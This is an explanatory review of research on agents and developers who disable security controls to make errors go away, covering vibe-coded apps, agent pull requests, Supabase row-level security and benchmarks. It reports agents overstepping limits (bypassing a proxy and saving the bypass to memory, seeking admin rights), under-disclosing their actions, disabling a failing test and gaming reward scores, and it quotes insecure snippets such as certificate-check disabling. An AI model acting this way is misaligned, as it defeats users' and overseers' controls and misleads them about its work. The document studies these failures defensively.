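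The pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 had 80 runs, and 53 of them contained a behaviour of medium or high severity. Half of the runs used Claude Code's `/goal` mode, which keeps the agent working until it reaches a target the user has set. The grader recorded 52 such behaviours in this mode and 39 without it. Across the pilot, the agent failed to disclose about a third of these behaviours.

In one `/goal` run, the user wanted a data file from a Google Sites page, and the server returned `404`. The agent worked out that a proxy was intercepting its requests and that only this site appeared to be blocked. It stopped and wrote a note about the block in the memory files that Claude Code keeps for later sessions. The `/goal` mode then prompted it to continue. The agent set `curl` to bypass the proxy and reached the real Google server, which didn't have the file either.

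The proxy was part of the experiment, but on an office network it could have been the company's security control. The agent saved the command to its memory file as a working bypass. In its final message, it told the user about the bypass but not about the note. The researchers did not test whether a later session would use the note.

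## The fix in AI-built applications

Jha and colleagues planted faults and recorded what agents did next. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) instead looked for flaws in applications already online and traced each flaw back to the change that introduced it. AI agents had written nearly all the code, through what is called vibe coding, in which a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent builds it. Disabling a security control to make an error disappear was one of eight recurring origins of the flaws.

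### How the researchers found and audited the applications

GitHub does not mark which projects AI wrote, so Deng and colleagues searched for traces that the tools leave. Claude Code creates a folder named `.claude/`. Lovable, a website that builds applications from a user's descriptions, puts its name in the page's metadata. The search found 74,800 repositories (project folders with their history of changes). The researchers removed tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and very small or very large ones, which left 38,078.

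They then estimated how much of each project AI had written. Agents often sign the message attached to a commit (a saved set of changes), for example by naming Claude as co-author. A project qualified only if an agent had signed its first commit, at least 90% of all its commits, and commits containing at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041 applications. Signatures are imperfect evidence of authorship because a person can edit a few lines by hand and let the agent commit them. The sample also excludes projects whose developers remove the signatures.

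Web applications made up 8,695 of the 9,041, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers picked 200 of these at random. Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every selected application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits per application produced 11,150 reports in total, many of them about the same flaw.

The researchers merged duplicates and checked that an AI commit had introduced each flaw, leaving 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach the weak code and sent a harmless probe to the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining candidates by hand and kept 1,186, which came from 182 of the 200 applications.

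The probing matters because a scan of the code alone also picks up flaws in code that never runs, as Onwuzurike and De Cristofaro found with Android's trust-all code. Claude Code had written many of the applications it audited, and it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Copilot's separate audits reduce that risk but don't remove it.

### Flaws that began as a fix

To find out where the flaws came from, two authors read the vulnerable code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments. Each described the cause without using preset categories, and they merged their descriptions into eight groups through discussion.

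The researchers named one group of vulnerabilities *function-fix side effects*. In these cases, an agent made a visible error go away by weakening or bypassing a security control. The error might be a failed login, a blocked operation, or a refused CORS preflight (the browser's advance request for permission). This group accounts for 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, or 8.4%. The researchers rated 77% of this group critical or high in severity, compared with about 65% of the other vulnerabilities.

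One example comes from an application named IPC, which used Supabase, a hosted database service that also handles logins. When Supabase returned an authentication error, the agent added a bypass login route that accepted credentials it had written into the source code. This let in the developer and anyone else who knew those credentials. Every application in the collection has its code on GitHub, so finding the credentials would have taken no skill.

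The Supabase login itself remained as strict as before, and whatever made it fail had not been fixed. A reviewer who checked only the login settings would have found nothing wrong, and a scanner that looks for settings such as `verify=False` would have found no match. An ordinary functional test would have passed because signing in now worked.

### Unfinished code and demonstration code

Two other groups in the study lie close to this one:

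| Group | How the flaw arose | Example | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-fix side effects | An agent weakened or bypassed a control to end an error | IPC's bypass login | 100 (8.4%) |
| Forgotten obligations | An agent left a security task for later and nobody finished it | A sign-in route that never checks the password | 50 (4.2%) |
| Demo-oriented design | An agent chose an insecure design because it was good enough to show people | Login tokens stored in the browser with an encoding that anyone can reverse | 174 (14.7%) |

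The sign-in route in an application named BoxCostPro looks up the user by email address and logs them in without checking a password. A comment explains that the password check must wait until the database has a column for passwords, and adds "For now, just log them in." This is arguably not a disabling fix, because there was no check yet to disable. But a password check written that day would have failed because the column was missing, so one could also say that the agent avoided an error it anticipated.

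IPC's login could be reclassified the other way. Hardcoded credentials are a typical shortcut for a demonstration, and whoever accepted the bypass may have meant to remove it later, as Credit Karma meant to remove its test setting. One change can be a response to an error, a temporary measure and a demo shortcut at once. Deng and colleagues gave each flaw a single origin, so they classified it by whichever of these was most visible in the code and the commit.

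Adding the three groups together gives 324 vulnerabilities, or 27%. That would be far too high an estimate of disabling fixes, since most demonstration code probably wasn't written in response to an error. But it gives an idea of how far another reader's count could be from 100.

### How far to trust the 8.4%

The 8.4% is a share of vulnerabilities. The share of applications with at least one disabling fix could be as high as half if each of the 100 flaws was in a different application, or much lower if a few careless projects held most of them. The figure also doesn't measure how often an agent disables a control when it encounters an error. If an agent encountered fifty login errors, repaired forty-nine and bypassed one, the data would include the bypass but not the forty-nine repairs. The 8.4% therefore can't be compared with the 28% rate of insecure repairs in Shen and colleagues' trial,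 where the researchers knew how many attempts there had been.

The share is also less stable than its one decimal place suggests. It was considerably higher in the paper's June 2026 version, which drew its 200 applications from a slightly different collection. For that collection, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications*, the researchers required AI to have written 85% of the commits and lines.

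| | June 2026 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Applications collected | 10,517 | 9,041 |
| Vulnerabilities in the 200 audited | 1,471 | 1,186 |
| Function-fix side effects | 213 (14.5%) | 100 (8.4%) |
| Forgotten obligations | 102 (6.9%) | 50 (4.2%) |
| Demo-oriented design | 237 (16.1%) | 174 (14.7%) |
| Security rules that nobody mentioned | 43.9% | 55.5% |

The total fell by a fifth, while the function-fix group fell by more than half. The researchers had raised the threshold and also tightened the validation. In June, candidates that the validating agent was unsure about still went to the human reviewers, but now only confirmed ones do. Some flaws may also have changed groups, since the share in the last row went up. Treating the true share as between one in twelve and one in seven seems safer than quoting either version alone.

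#### Reading a motive from a commit

A repository keeps the change, the commit message and any comments, but seldom the error, which appeared in a terminal, a browser console or a conversation with the agent. When the agent adds a bypass right after a login error and leaves a comment about it, the reason for the change is fairly clear. It is much harder to determine when an agent commits a whole feature at once with a wildcard CORS header already in it, since the agent may have added the header in response to a CORS error or included it by default.

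Deng and colleagues would probably have put such a header in their largest group, *hidden security rules*, which holds 658 flaws where the code broke a security requirement the user had never mentioned. Fixes that an agent made by disabling a control before its first commit would therefore tend to be counted in that group, which makes 100 an undercount. Some of the 100 may also be misclassified, because a reader who has just seen "fix" in a commit message may be quick to see a weakened control as the fix.

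A commit also doesn't show whether the user asked for the bypass, perhaps by typing something like "just let me in for now". The researchers put only nine vulnerabilities in their group for insecure user instructions, but a repository rarely includes the conversation where such an instruction would appear.

#### No comparison with human developers

None of this shows that agents disable controls more often than people do. In the June version, Deng and colleagues compare their results with figures from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web security risks. Flaws that let users reach data or actions they shouldn't appeared in 75.5% of the AI-built applications, compared with 3.74% in OWASP's data, which Vaughan reports as a twentyfold difference.

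The current version more reasonably offers the OWASP figures for reference only. Four AI audits, a live probe and two human readers went over each of the 200 applications, and nobody has put a matched set of human-written applications through the same process. OWASP also sorts flaws by type, not motive, so even a fair comparison of those figures would not measure how often security controls were disabled to clear an error. Human developers do this too, as the Stack Overflow threads show.

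### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Many of the people who built those 200 applications probably had nobody to review the code, whereas established open-source projects usually have reviewers. An agent contributing to such a project submits its change as a *pull request*, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. Several research teams have studied these requests using AIDev, a public dataset that includes 33,596 pull requests by five agents to projects with some following on GitHub.

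Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the titles and descriptions of agents' pull requests for security words, read the 2,598 matches and judged 1,293 of them to be security work. Maintainers were more cautious with these than with agents' other pull requests. They merged 61.5% of the security requests they closed, compared with 77.3% of the others, and took a median of 3.9 hours to decide, compared with less than seven minutes for the others.

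However, Siddiq and colleagues counted a pull request as security work only if its main purpose was to prevent, find or repair a security problem. An agent that switches off CSRF protection to get rid of a `403` would more likely describe the change as fixing a form bug. They would then have placed it among the non-security pull requests, which maintainers typically settled within minutes. Their list of what agents did in the security pull requests includes adding input checks and changing login code, but not removing or loosening a control.

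In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests from the same dataset and ran Semgrep, a code scanner, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one finding.

Reviewers did not noticeably filter these out. Across the five agents combined, maintainers merged 51 of the 104 flagged requests, rejected 29 and had not yet decided on 24. Flagged requests made up 14% of all merged requests and 13% of all rejected ones. Some findings will have been false alarms, or too minor to hold up a useful change, so this does not show that reviewers let 51 real vulnerabilities through.

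Only a small part of the findings could concern disabled controls. More than a third were inefficient text-matching patterns that an attacker could use to slow a program down. Faulty certificate validation was among the main findings for one agent, Cursor, with five findings in 12 requests that were still open. All five could come from a single request.

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 pull requests to Python projects that maintainers closed without anyone commenting. OpenAI's Codex submitted 4,557 of these, and maintainers merged 95.7% of the Codex requests. Of all 4,762 requests, 98.5% left the number of Semgrep findings in the project unchanged.

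That is mildly reassuring about code that nobody discussed, but a change that repairs one flaw and adds another leaves the total unchanged. Scanners also mostly look for dangerous code that is present, so if an agent deletes the line that makes a page require a login, the scanner may have nothing to flag. To count removed controls, somebody would have to read the deleted lines, which neither Hasan and colleagues nor Rabbi and colleagues set out to do.

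Human review is often missing where a loosened control can do a lot of damage. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) covers agents' requests to change an application together with the files that control how it is built and deployed. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of these requests were merged without human inspection. Project owners merging their own agents' work don't fully explain this, because among outside contributors with no special rights, a request from an agent still had 63.7% lower odds of human review.

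Deployment files can contain network rules, account permissions, and the automated tests that a change must pass. An agent that can edit those tests can remove a test that its own change fails.

### Lovable and the control that nobody set up

The best-known security problem in AI-built applications looks at first like a mass case of disabled controls. In applications that Lovable generates, code in the visitor's browser typically connects directly to a Supabase database, using a key that every visitor can see, which is normal for Supabase. Only row-level security keeps one user from reading everybody's records. It consists of database rules that specify which rows each user may read or change.

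On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer changed a database request sent by Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and got back the email addresses of about 500 users. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a later script that visited the home pages of 1,645 Lovable projects and altered each database request to ask for everything. The script found 303 exposed endpoints in 170 projects (10.3%). Some of these endpoints returned personal details, payment records or keys to other services.

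Palmer worked for Replit, which also sells AI coding tools and so had a commercial interest in the finding. But an engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company, found the same problem independently in April. The script may also have missed a lot, because it checked only home pages and never logged in.

The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists the problem as CVE-2025-48757. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) marks the entry as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application.

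As far as the record shows, most of these developers had not switched anything off. In *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) attributes the problem to missing or insufficient defaults. Supabase turns on row-level security (RLS) for tables created in its dashboard, but a table created with an SQL command needs an extra line to turn it on. Without that line the application works normally, but an attacker's requests also succeed. Supabase writes on its blog, "Get RLS wrong and nothing throws an error." Customers who never saw an error also had little reason to suspect that they had a responsibility to take up.

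An error comes only when someone turns row-level security on. PostgreSQL, the database that Supabase uses, then refuses every row until a policy allows it. The application's lists come up empty and its attempts to save data fail. Two policies would end the failure:

```sql
-- everybody may read every order
CREATE POLICY "read orders" ON orders
  FOR SELECT USING (true);

-- logged-in users may read their own orders
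CREATE POLICY "read own orders" ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO authenticated
  USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = user_id);
```

| State of the table | What the developer sees | What a stranger with the public key can read |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | A working application | Every row |
| On, with no policy | Empty lists and refused writes | Nothing |
| On, with `USING (true)` | A working application | Every row |
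| On, with a policy that matches rows to their owner | A working application | Nothing |

A developer who leaves row-level security off has omitted a control, while one who turns it on, sees the application break and writes `USING (true)` for private data has made a disabling fix. Palmer's script would not have distinguished the two cases, so we can't tell how many of the 170 projects belong to each.

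Lovable's response may have encouraged the always-true policy. In April 2025 the company added a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a table had any policy, so a developer or an agent could clear its warning by adding a `USING (true)` policy.

Linkable was still unsafe in May, although row-level security by then appeared to work for logged-in users. Palmer removed the login header from a request and could read the data again. Palmer also added a record marked "paid" without paying the site's $2 fee.

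Omitted security controls seem to be more common than disabled ones in AI-built software. In Deng and colleagues' study, missing row-level security fits best in the hidden-rules group, which is more than six times the size of the function-fix group. But the hidden-rules group also includes other omissions, such as failing to sanitize external text before displaying it.

### Incidents that record the error

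IPC's bypass login is the clearest documented case of an agent removing protection in response to an error, because the repository links the change to the failure. Incident reports usually start with the discovery of exposed data and trace it back only to the faulty setting.

The head of IndiaNIC, a software development firm, describes an application built by an AI tool in which row-level security was on for more than 30 tables, as the tool had reported, but every policy was `using (true)`. Four lines of code were enough to read one table's records for every customer on the platform. The firm's head calls such policies by far the most common finding in the AI-written code its teams review, and describes mistakes of this kind as the shortest way to clear an error message.

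That explanation fits how row-level security behaves, since an application with no policies does break. But the firm, which makes money repairing such applications, inferred it from finished code. An agent could equally have written `using (true)` before anything failed.

Researchers at Georgia Tech are collecting cases more systematically. Their Vibe Security Radar starts from the commit that fixed a published vulnerability and uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. It then checks that commit for an AI tool's signature, and language models check whether the commit caused the vulnerability. It counted at least 35 vulnerabilities for March 2026, up from six in January and 15 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Growing use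 of the tools would raise the count even if the code were getting no worse.

The method identifies the tool that wrote a flaw, but not the problem the code was meant to fix. It may also work least well for removed controls. When a repair only puts back a missing check, the new lines have no earlier version for `git blame` to trace, so the commit that deleted the check is harder to find.

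## Why people and models arrive at the same fix

Askers on Stack Overflow accepted `csrf().disable()`, administrators granted `ALL` on a database table, and the agent that built IPC added a login that bypassed Supabase. People and language models write programs very differently, but they judge whether a fix worked in much the same way. The asker sees the program run, the administrator stops getting complaints, and the agent sees its tests pass. These signals change when the error disappears, but they don't reveal that the protection is gone too.

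Stack Overflow readers and companies that train models rely on similar signals to judge fixes. Readers have votes and accepted answers, while companies ask people to rate answers and run the models' code against automated tests. A careful rater would mark down an answer that removes a protection, but a rater who checks only whether the error is gone would not. The research below deals with tests, so the point about raters is an inference.

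### How selection favours the disabling fix

When fixes are judged only by whether the error stops, a secure fix and an insecure one that both stop it score the same. The bias towards insecure fixes arises because disabling a security control stops the error whatever caused it, while a repair works only if it matches the cause.

Suppose 100 developers get the same certificate error. Fifty switch the check off, and the error goes away for all of them. The other 50 try a repair, but only 20 of the repairs match the cause and work. Of the 70 fixes that worked, 71% switched the check off, although only half the developers tried that.

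If the next 100 developers choose in proportion to what worked for this group, 71 of them will switch the check off. In the two groups after that, 86 and then 94 will. Each round multiplies the odds of a disabling fix by 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that an attempted repair works. Here *p* is 0.4, so the odds rise from 1 to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6. This can happen even if no developer likes insecure code or knows that the fix is insecure.

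The numbers are invented, but something similar can happen on forums, where people copy answers that worked for others, and in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Both are more complicated than the example, since forum users post warnings and companies can reward secure code as well as working code. The bias also shrinks as repairs get easier and disappears at *p* = 1, so disabling fixes should be most common where the correct repair is hard to find. The trust-all snippets on Stack Overflow fit this pattern, because askers accepted them more often than the largest group of secure snippets.

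### One missing token, two patches

An online shop built on Spring has a page where customers change their delivery address. The page sends the new address with a script, and whoever wrote the script forgot the CSRF token. Every attempt to save an address returns `403 Forbidden`. Either of these patches ends the error:

```js
// the page sends the token
fetch("/account/address", {
  method: "POST",
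  headers: { "X-CSRF-TOKEN": token },
  body: form
});
```

```java
// the server stops asking for it
http.csrf(csrf -> csrf.ignoringRequestMatchers("/account/address"));
```

The shop has ten functional tests for this page. Each logs in, opens the page, fills in the form and checks the result. One enters an ordinary address, another enters an address with accents, and another leaves out the postcode and checks for a message about it. The shop also has one negative test, which posts an address without a token and checks that the server refuses it.

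| Version of the program | Functional tests passed | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 0 of 10 | Passes |
| Page sends the token | 10 of 10 | Passes |
| Server exempts the route | 10 of 10 | Fails |

With the route exempt, a malicious page can redirect a customer's parcels, but both patches pass every functional test. Adding more functional tests would not help, because they check only that permitted actions succeed, and both patches let every permitted action succeed. The patches give different results only for forbidden requests, which these tests don't include.

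A careless functional test can even favour the wrong patch. A developer might write a test that posts straight to `/account/address` without opening the page first, because that is quicker. That request has no token, so it looks just like a forged one. The patch that sends the token from the page would fail this test, and the exemption would pass it.

Negative tests are not enough either, because the unpatched program passes the negative test by refusing everybody. *PRECEPT* (2026), a method for improving coding agents, counts security only for code that works, because "code that rejects every input passes them."

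One negative test can also miss an incomplete defence. A server that checks whether a token is present, but not whether it is the right one, would refuse the post in this test and still accept a forged post with a made-up token. Such defences are common. *DualGauge* (2025) examined 60 failed attempts by models and coding agents and found that most of the security failures had a defence that blocked only some attacks.

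The same thing happens outside textbook examples. For *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), researchers had models write network software and then attacked it. The model Kimi 2.6 wrote three programs that put message fragments back together. All three passed all the public tests, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs never checked whether fragments overlapped, although the notes given to the model included that rule. The tests checked only that messages were assembled correctly and never required a program to reject input.

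### SusVibes: the same comparison on real projects

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SusVibes from changes that repaired known vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. For each change, they went back to the version just before the repair and deleted the whole affected feature. A model then wrote a request for the feature without mentioning security. The agent under test gets the request and the project, and has to write the feature again.

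The researchers kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired code passed both. The 186 tasks average 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests each. In every task, people had shipped a vulnerability that the functional tests did not detect. The selection rule guarantees this, so the result doesn't show how often functional tests miss flaws in general.

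SusVibes scores whether code works separately from whether it is secure. Of the twelve combinations of model and agent software, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, an open-source harness, produced working code most often. Its code worked for 57.0% of the tasks, but was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Across all twelve combinations, the share of tasks with code that was both working and secure ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

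In one solution, the agent wrote a password-checking function for Django, a Python web framework, that returned immediately if an account had no usable password. Django's own version runs a fake check first, so that the reply takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist. Testing correct logins would not reveal this flaw.

The models tested in SusVibes date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The benchmark's tasks cover 79 types of weakness, including those involving certificate checks, CSRF, file permissions and missing authentication, but the researchers group their results into broader categories. None of the tasks starts from an error to fix, so SusVibes measures missing protections rather than fixes that disable them.

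### Four explanations for models

The selection argument explains how a disabling fix can survive testing. It doesn't explain why a model would write one to begin with. There are four main candidates, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models repeat insecure text from their training | They switch off the same controls as people do, about as often, and cleaner training text reduces the habit |
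| Training rewards visible completion | Working code improves faster than secure code, and changing the reward changes the habit |
| Models do not know the risk | They fail to spot the flaw when asked, and naming it leads to secure code |
| Models lack what the correct repair needs | Disabling fixes cluster where a certificate, permission or person is out of reach |

#### Repeating insecure text

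*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that flawed training code leads to flawed output. The researchers gave a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters further training on 4.4 million Python functions, about 5% of which Semgrep had flagged for a problem. They trained a second copy on the same functions without the flagged ones and those with syntax errors, then asked both copies to write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's, and the two did equally well on a separate test of correctness.

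Most of the flagged problems had nothing to do with security. The published percentages imply that security findings fell from roughly 5,000 to 2,800, a smaller drop than for other problems. The researchers also used the same scanner, Semgrep, to clean the training data and to score the results, so the second model may have learned to avoid what Semgrep recognises rather than insecure code in general. A similar trial in *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) had results in the same direction but adds little evidence, because it tested only five requests and most of the resulting code didn't work.

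Widely copied mistakes turn up in models' answers. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traces one vulnerable pattern through projects on GitHub. The pattern lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder. When the researchers asked popular chatbots for code of this kind, 76 of 80 answers had the flaw. After they asked the chatbots to secure the code, 42 of 80 still had it. These were older chatbots, including GPT-3.5, and the test can't show that the models learned the flaw from the copies the researchers found.

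In Rashidi's small test, no model answer disabled Spring's CSRF protection, but models used wildcard origins slightly more often than people did. This fits poorly with the idea that models simply repeat Stack Overflow, because a model that did so should have reproduced both habits. However, the samples are far too small to rule repetition out, and models also learn from many other sources. The models' choice may also depend on what the task requires. A new Spring application works without any line about CSRF, but a CORS setting needs some origin, and `*` is the shortest one.

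Models also repeat code that is in front of them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents filled in missing parts of real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. With insecure code nearby, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

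When agents wrote whole web applications next to unrelated insecure ones, the effect was much smaller, at 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring applications. Asking agents to follow the existing style increased the copying, and warning them about existing code reduced it but did not stop it. None of the tasks involved certificates or CSRF, but an agent that finds `verify=False` in one file of a project seems likely to add it elsewhere, and a person would probably copy the line too.

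#### Rewarding visible completion

There is fairly good evidence that functional tests dominate training. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which builds security tests for training agents, reports that existing training collections rely largely on functional tests for supervision. This does not show that such training makes models disable security controls.

Results from newer models do not consistently fit this explanation. On SusVibes with the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code for 50.5% of tasks, up from 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%. With the SWE-agent harness, both shares doubled. Google may also have changed much besides the reward between the two models.

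A cleaner test changes only the reward. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for secure code and rewards for keeping its code close to what it wrote before. The share of secure answers rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, but only to 48.1% when the researchers left out the security reward.

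So the model became more secure only when training rewarded security. If rewarding completion weakens protections, one might expect training without a security reward to make the model less secure, but it didn't. The experiment is a weak test of that idea, because the other rewards measured similarity to the model's earlier code, not success in tests. A model that has to stay close to its earlier code has little room to delete a check.

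*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which reward and security did diverge. Half the reward came from passing functional tests and half from a security score, which either estimated security or measured it by attacking the running program. With the estimated scores, a model with 3 billion parameters kept earning more reward while its share of working and secure code on new tasks fell, because it had learned to satisfy the scores even where they didn't reflect security. That share ended at 39% and 29% with the two estimated scores, and at 49% with the attack-based score.

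Tests can have the same effect while an agent is working, without any training. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, attacks on web software written by MiniMax 2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests. When it could revise its code until the tests passed, it passed them all, but the attacks succeeded 42% of the time. The researchers suggest that it introduced new weaknesses while repairing code for the tests. This is one result from one model, and under a third setup the rate was 25% again, but the increase is close to what the selection argument predicts.

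#### Not knowing the risk

Some of the developers whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed did not understand what certificate checks were for, but models usually do. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked four models 6,382 questions about published rules for secure coding, such as why breaking a rule is dangerous and when the rule applies. The models' average scores ranged from 86% to 97%. Two of the models also wrote code for 119 short programming tasks, without special prompts or extra training. One produced working and secure code 41.2% of the time and the other 60.5%.

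Across ten models, those that knew the rules better also tended to write more secure working code, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on the short tasks. A generally stronger model would do better at both, so the correlation can't show that knowing the rules caused the better code.

Models can often find the flaws in their own work as well. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) showed models 89 pieces of flawed code that the models had written, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. The flaws were mostly in memory handling and arithmetic, and the researchers sell a tool that finds such mistakes. The figure also covers only flawed code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. Sun and colleagues found that newer agents identified their own vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed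 to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases.

A model that recognises a flaw under questioning may simply not think of it while writing. If so, telling it what to watch for should help a lot. Zhao and colleagues tried this on SusVibes with Claude 4 Sonnet, whose instructions already included a general reminder about security. In one version, the agent first picked the likely weaknesses from a list. In the other, the researchers told it the actual type of weakness in each task. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks:

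| What the agent received | Working solutions, of 186 | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 |
| List of weaknesses to choose from | 93 | 27 |
| Actual type of weakness | 103 | 28 |

Naming the weakness added six secure solutions, but 75 of the 103 working solutions the agent wrote with this help were still insecure. Choosing from the list made the agent break more features, and it picked about seven weakness types per task when there was usually only one.

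Ignorance of the general risk therefore explains little of the failure. But an agent that knows category names like "CSRF" or "improper certificate validation" may still not see which line creates the problem, or may write an incomplete defence. A disabling fix could be an easier case, since `verify=False` is a single line with a well-known meaning, and it would be surprising if a recent model didn't know what it does. The models that Sajadi and colleagues tested didn't mention it, but nobody had asked them about it.

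#### Lacking what the correct repair needs

A developer behind a company proxy needs the company's root certificate, and an administrator needs to know which account the system refused. The trial by Shen and colleagues showed how much such details improve administrators' repairs. An agent can also lack a file, a permission, or someone to ask.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 102 repair tasks that agents could solve. They first broke the environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only or removing a package. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that belonged to the administrator. Within five steps the system had refused its edit and its `chmod`. The agent then tried to get administrator rights, disabled the failing test and continued until it reached the 80-step limit.

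Disabling the test resembles disabling a security control, because it hides the failure and leaves the bug. The researchers counted this kind of action as unsafe, along with guessing passwords and reading protected credentials, but they did not count trying `chmod`. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 3.89% of runs contained an unsafe request after the agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck. After the researchers gave agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, that rate fell to 0.68%, and the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

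This shows that many agents stop looking for ways around an obstacle once they have an accepted way to report it. The researchers attribute the workarounds to training that pushes agents to complete tasks, but they did not vary the training, and lacking the means to finish would explain the results just as well. Both probably contribute, since being stuck matters most to an agent that is trying hard to finish. No task involved a certificate error, and most of the models rarely made unsafe requests even without the tool.

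Better tools can also improve code when nothing is blocking the model. When Patir and colleagues gave one of their models files, a command line and a place to run its programs, its share of working and secure solutions on the short tasks rose from 60.5% to 91.6%, although its knowledge of the rules had not changed. On whole web applications, the gain was much smaller, from 34.2% to 41.8%.

Some disabling fixes happen even when nothing needed for a proper fix is missing. In the shop with the broken address page, the agent has the page, the server's settings and the token the server issues. Lack of access may not fully explain the certificate example either. In Cisco's support case, the company's root certificate was already on the machine, and only the Node.js setting was missing. An agent in that position could find the file with a few commands, but it would have to keep looking after `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0`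 had already made the error go away.

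## What has been shown to reduce the practice

Fuller server logs sharply reduced administrators' insecure fixes, and giving AI agents a way to ask a person for help sharply reduced their unsafe requests. Platform owners and researchers have also tried safer defaults, warnings beside insecure code, scanner rules, different prompts and extra training for models. Few of these trials began with a security error, so most of the results apply only indirectly to fixes that disable security controls.

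### Certificate checks by default in Python

Before versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3, Python's built-in web client accepted any certificate for an `https` address without raising an error. *PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014), a formal proposal to change the language, proposed verifying certificates by default. Some connections would then appear to break, but Gaynor argued that they were already failing silently, because a user who types `https` expects the program to check the server's identity.

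Developers whose servers had valid certificates gained protection without doing anything. Those with self-signed certificates got an error they had never seen before, along with two documented ways to remove it:

```python
# for one connection
urllib.request.urlopen(url, context=ssl._create_unverified_context())

# for every HTTPS connection the built-in client makes
ssl._create_default_https_context = ssl._create_unverified_context
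```

Gaynor strongly discouraged the program-wide version and meant it for administrators of old systems, not for applications or libraries.

An easy way to turn off certificate checks helped Python's safe default get accepted. Peterson (2014), in *PEP 476*, a mailing-list message about the proposal, quotes Python's creator, Guido van Rossum. Van Rossum had supported the change for Python 2.7 because he assumed developers could turn the check off with one parameter, and he reconsidered when he learned that they could not yet do so. The new default still caused trouble on private company networks with self-signed certificates, so *PEP 493* gave administrators a way to install a newer Python 2.7 without accepting the new checks.

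A safe default gives developers more occasions to disable a check, because it turns a silent weakness into a visible error. It is still an improvement, since anyone who switches the check off now leaves a line of code that a reviewer can search for, whereas the old default left nothing to find. But nobody seems to have counted how many Python programs verified certificates before and after the default changed, so the effect is unmeasured.

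### How many Android developers undid a default

Android has better numbers. In 2016, Android 7 introduced the network security configuration, an XML file in which developers list the certificate issuers an app trusts and say whether it may use unencrypted HTTP. Android 7 also stopped apps from trusting certificates that the phone's user had installed, and Android 9 blocked plain HTTP by default. A developer can undo both defaults in the same file:

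```xml
<network-security-config>
  <base-config cleartextTrafficPermitted="true">
    <trust-anchors>
      <certificates src="system" />
      <certificates src="user" />
    </trust-anchors>
  </base-config>
</network-security-config>
```

Oltrogge and colleagues collected 1,335,322 free apps from Google Play and found that 99,212 had their own configuration. About 89% of those weakened the defaults. That figure is easy to misread, because people who write such a file usually have a reason to, and the number of files rose steeply once Android 9 began blocking HTTP. It is more useful to ask how many of the apps subject to each default undid it:

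| Default | Apps it applied to | Apps that undid it |
|---|---|---|
| No plain HTTP (Android 9) | 565,910 | At least 239,665 (42%) |
| No trust in user-installed certificates (Android 7) | 1,098,479 | 8,606 (0.8%) |

The first row combines two published counts. 84,060 apps re-enabled HTTP for some or all servers in the configuration file, and 174,369 apps did so with a single attribute in the manifest, the app's main settings file. At most 18,764 apps are in both counts.

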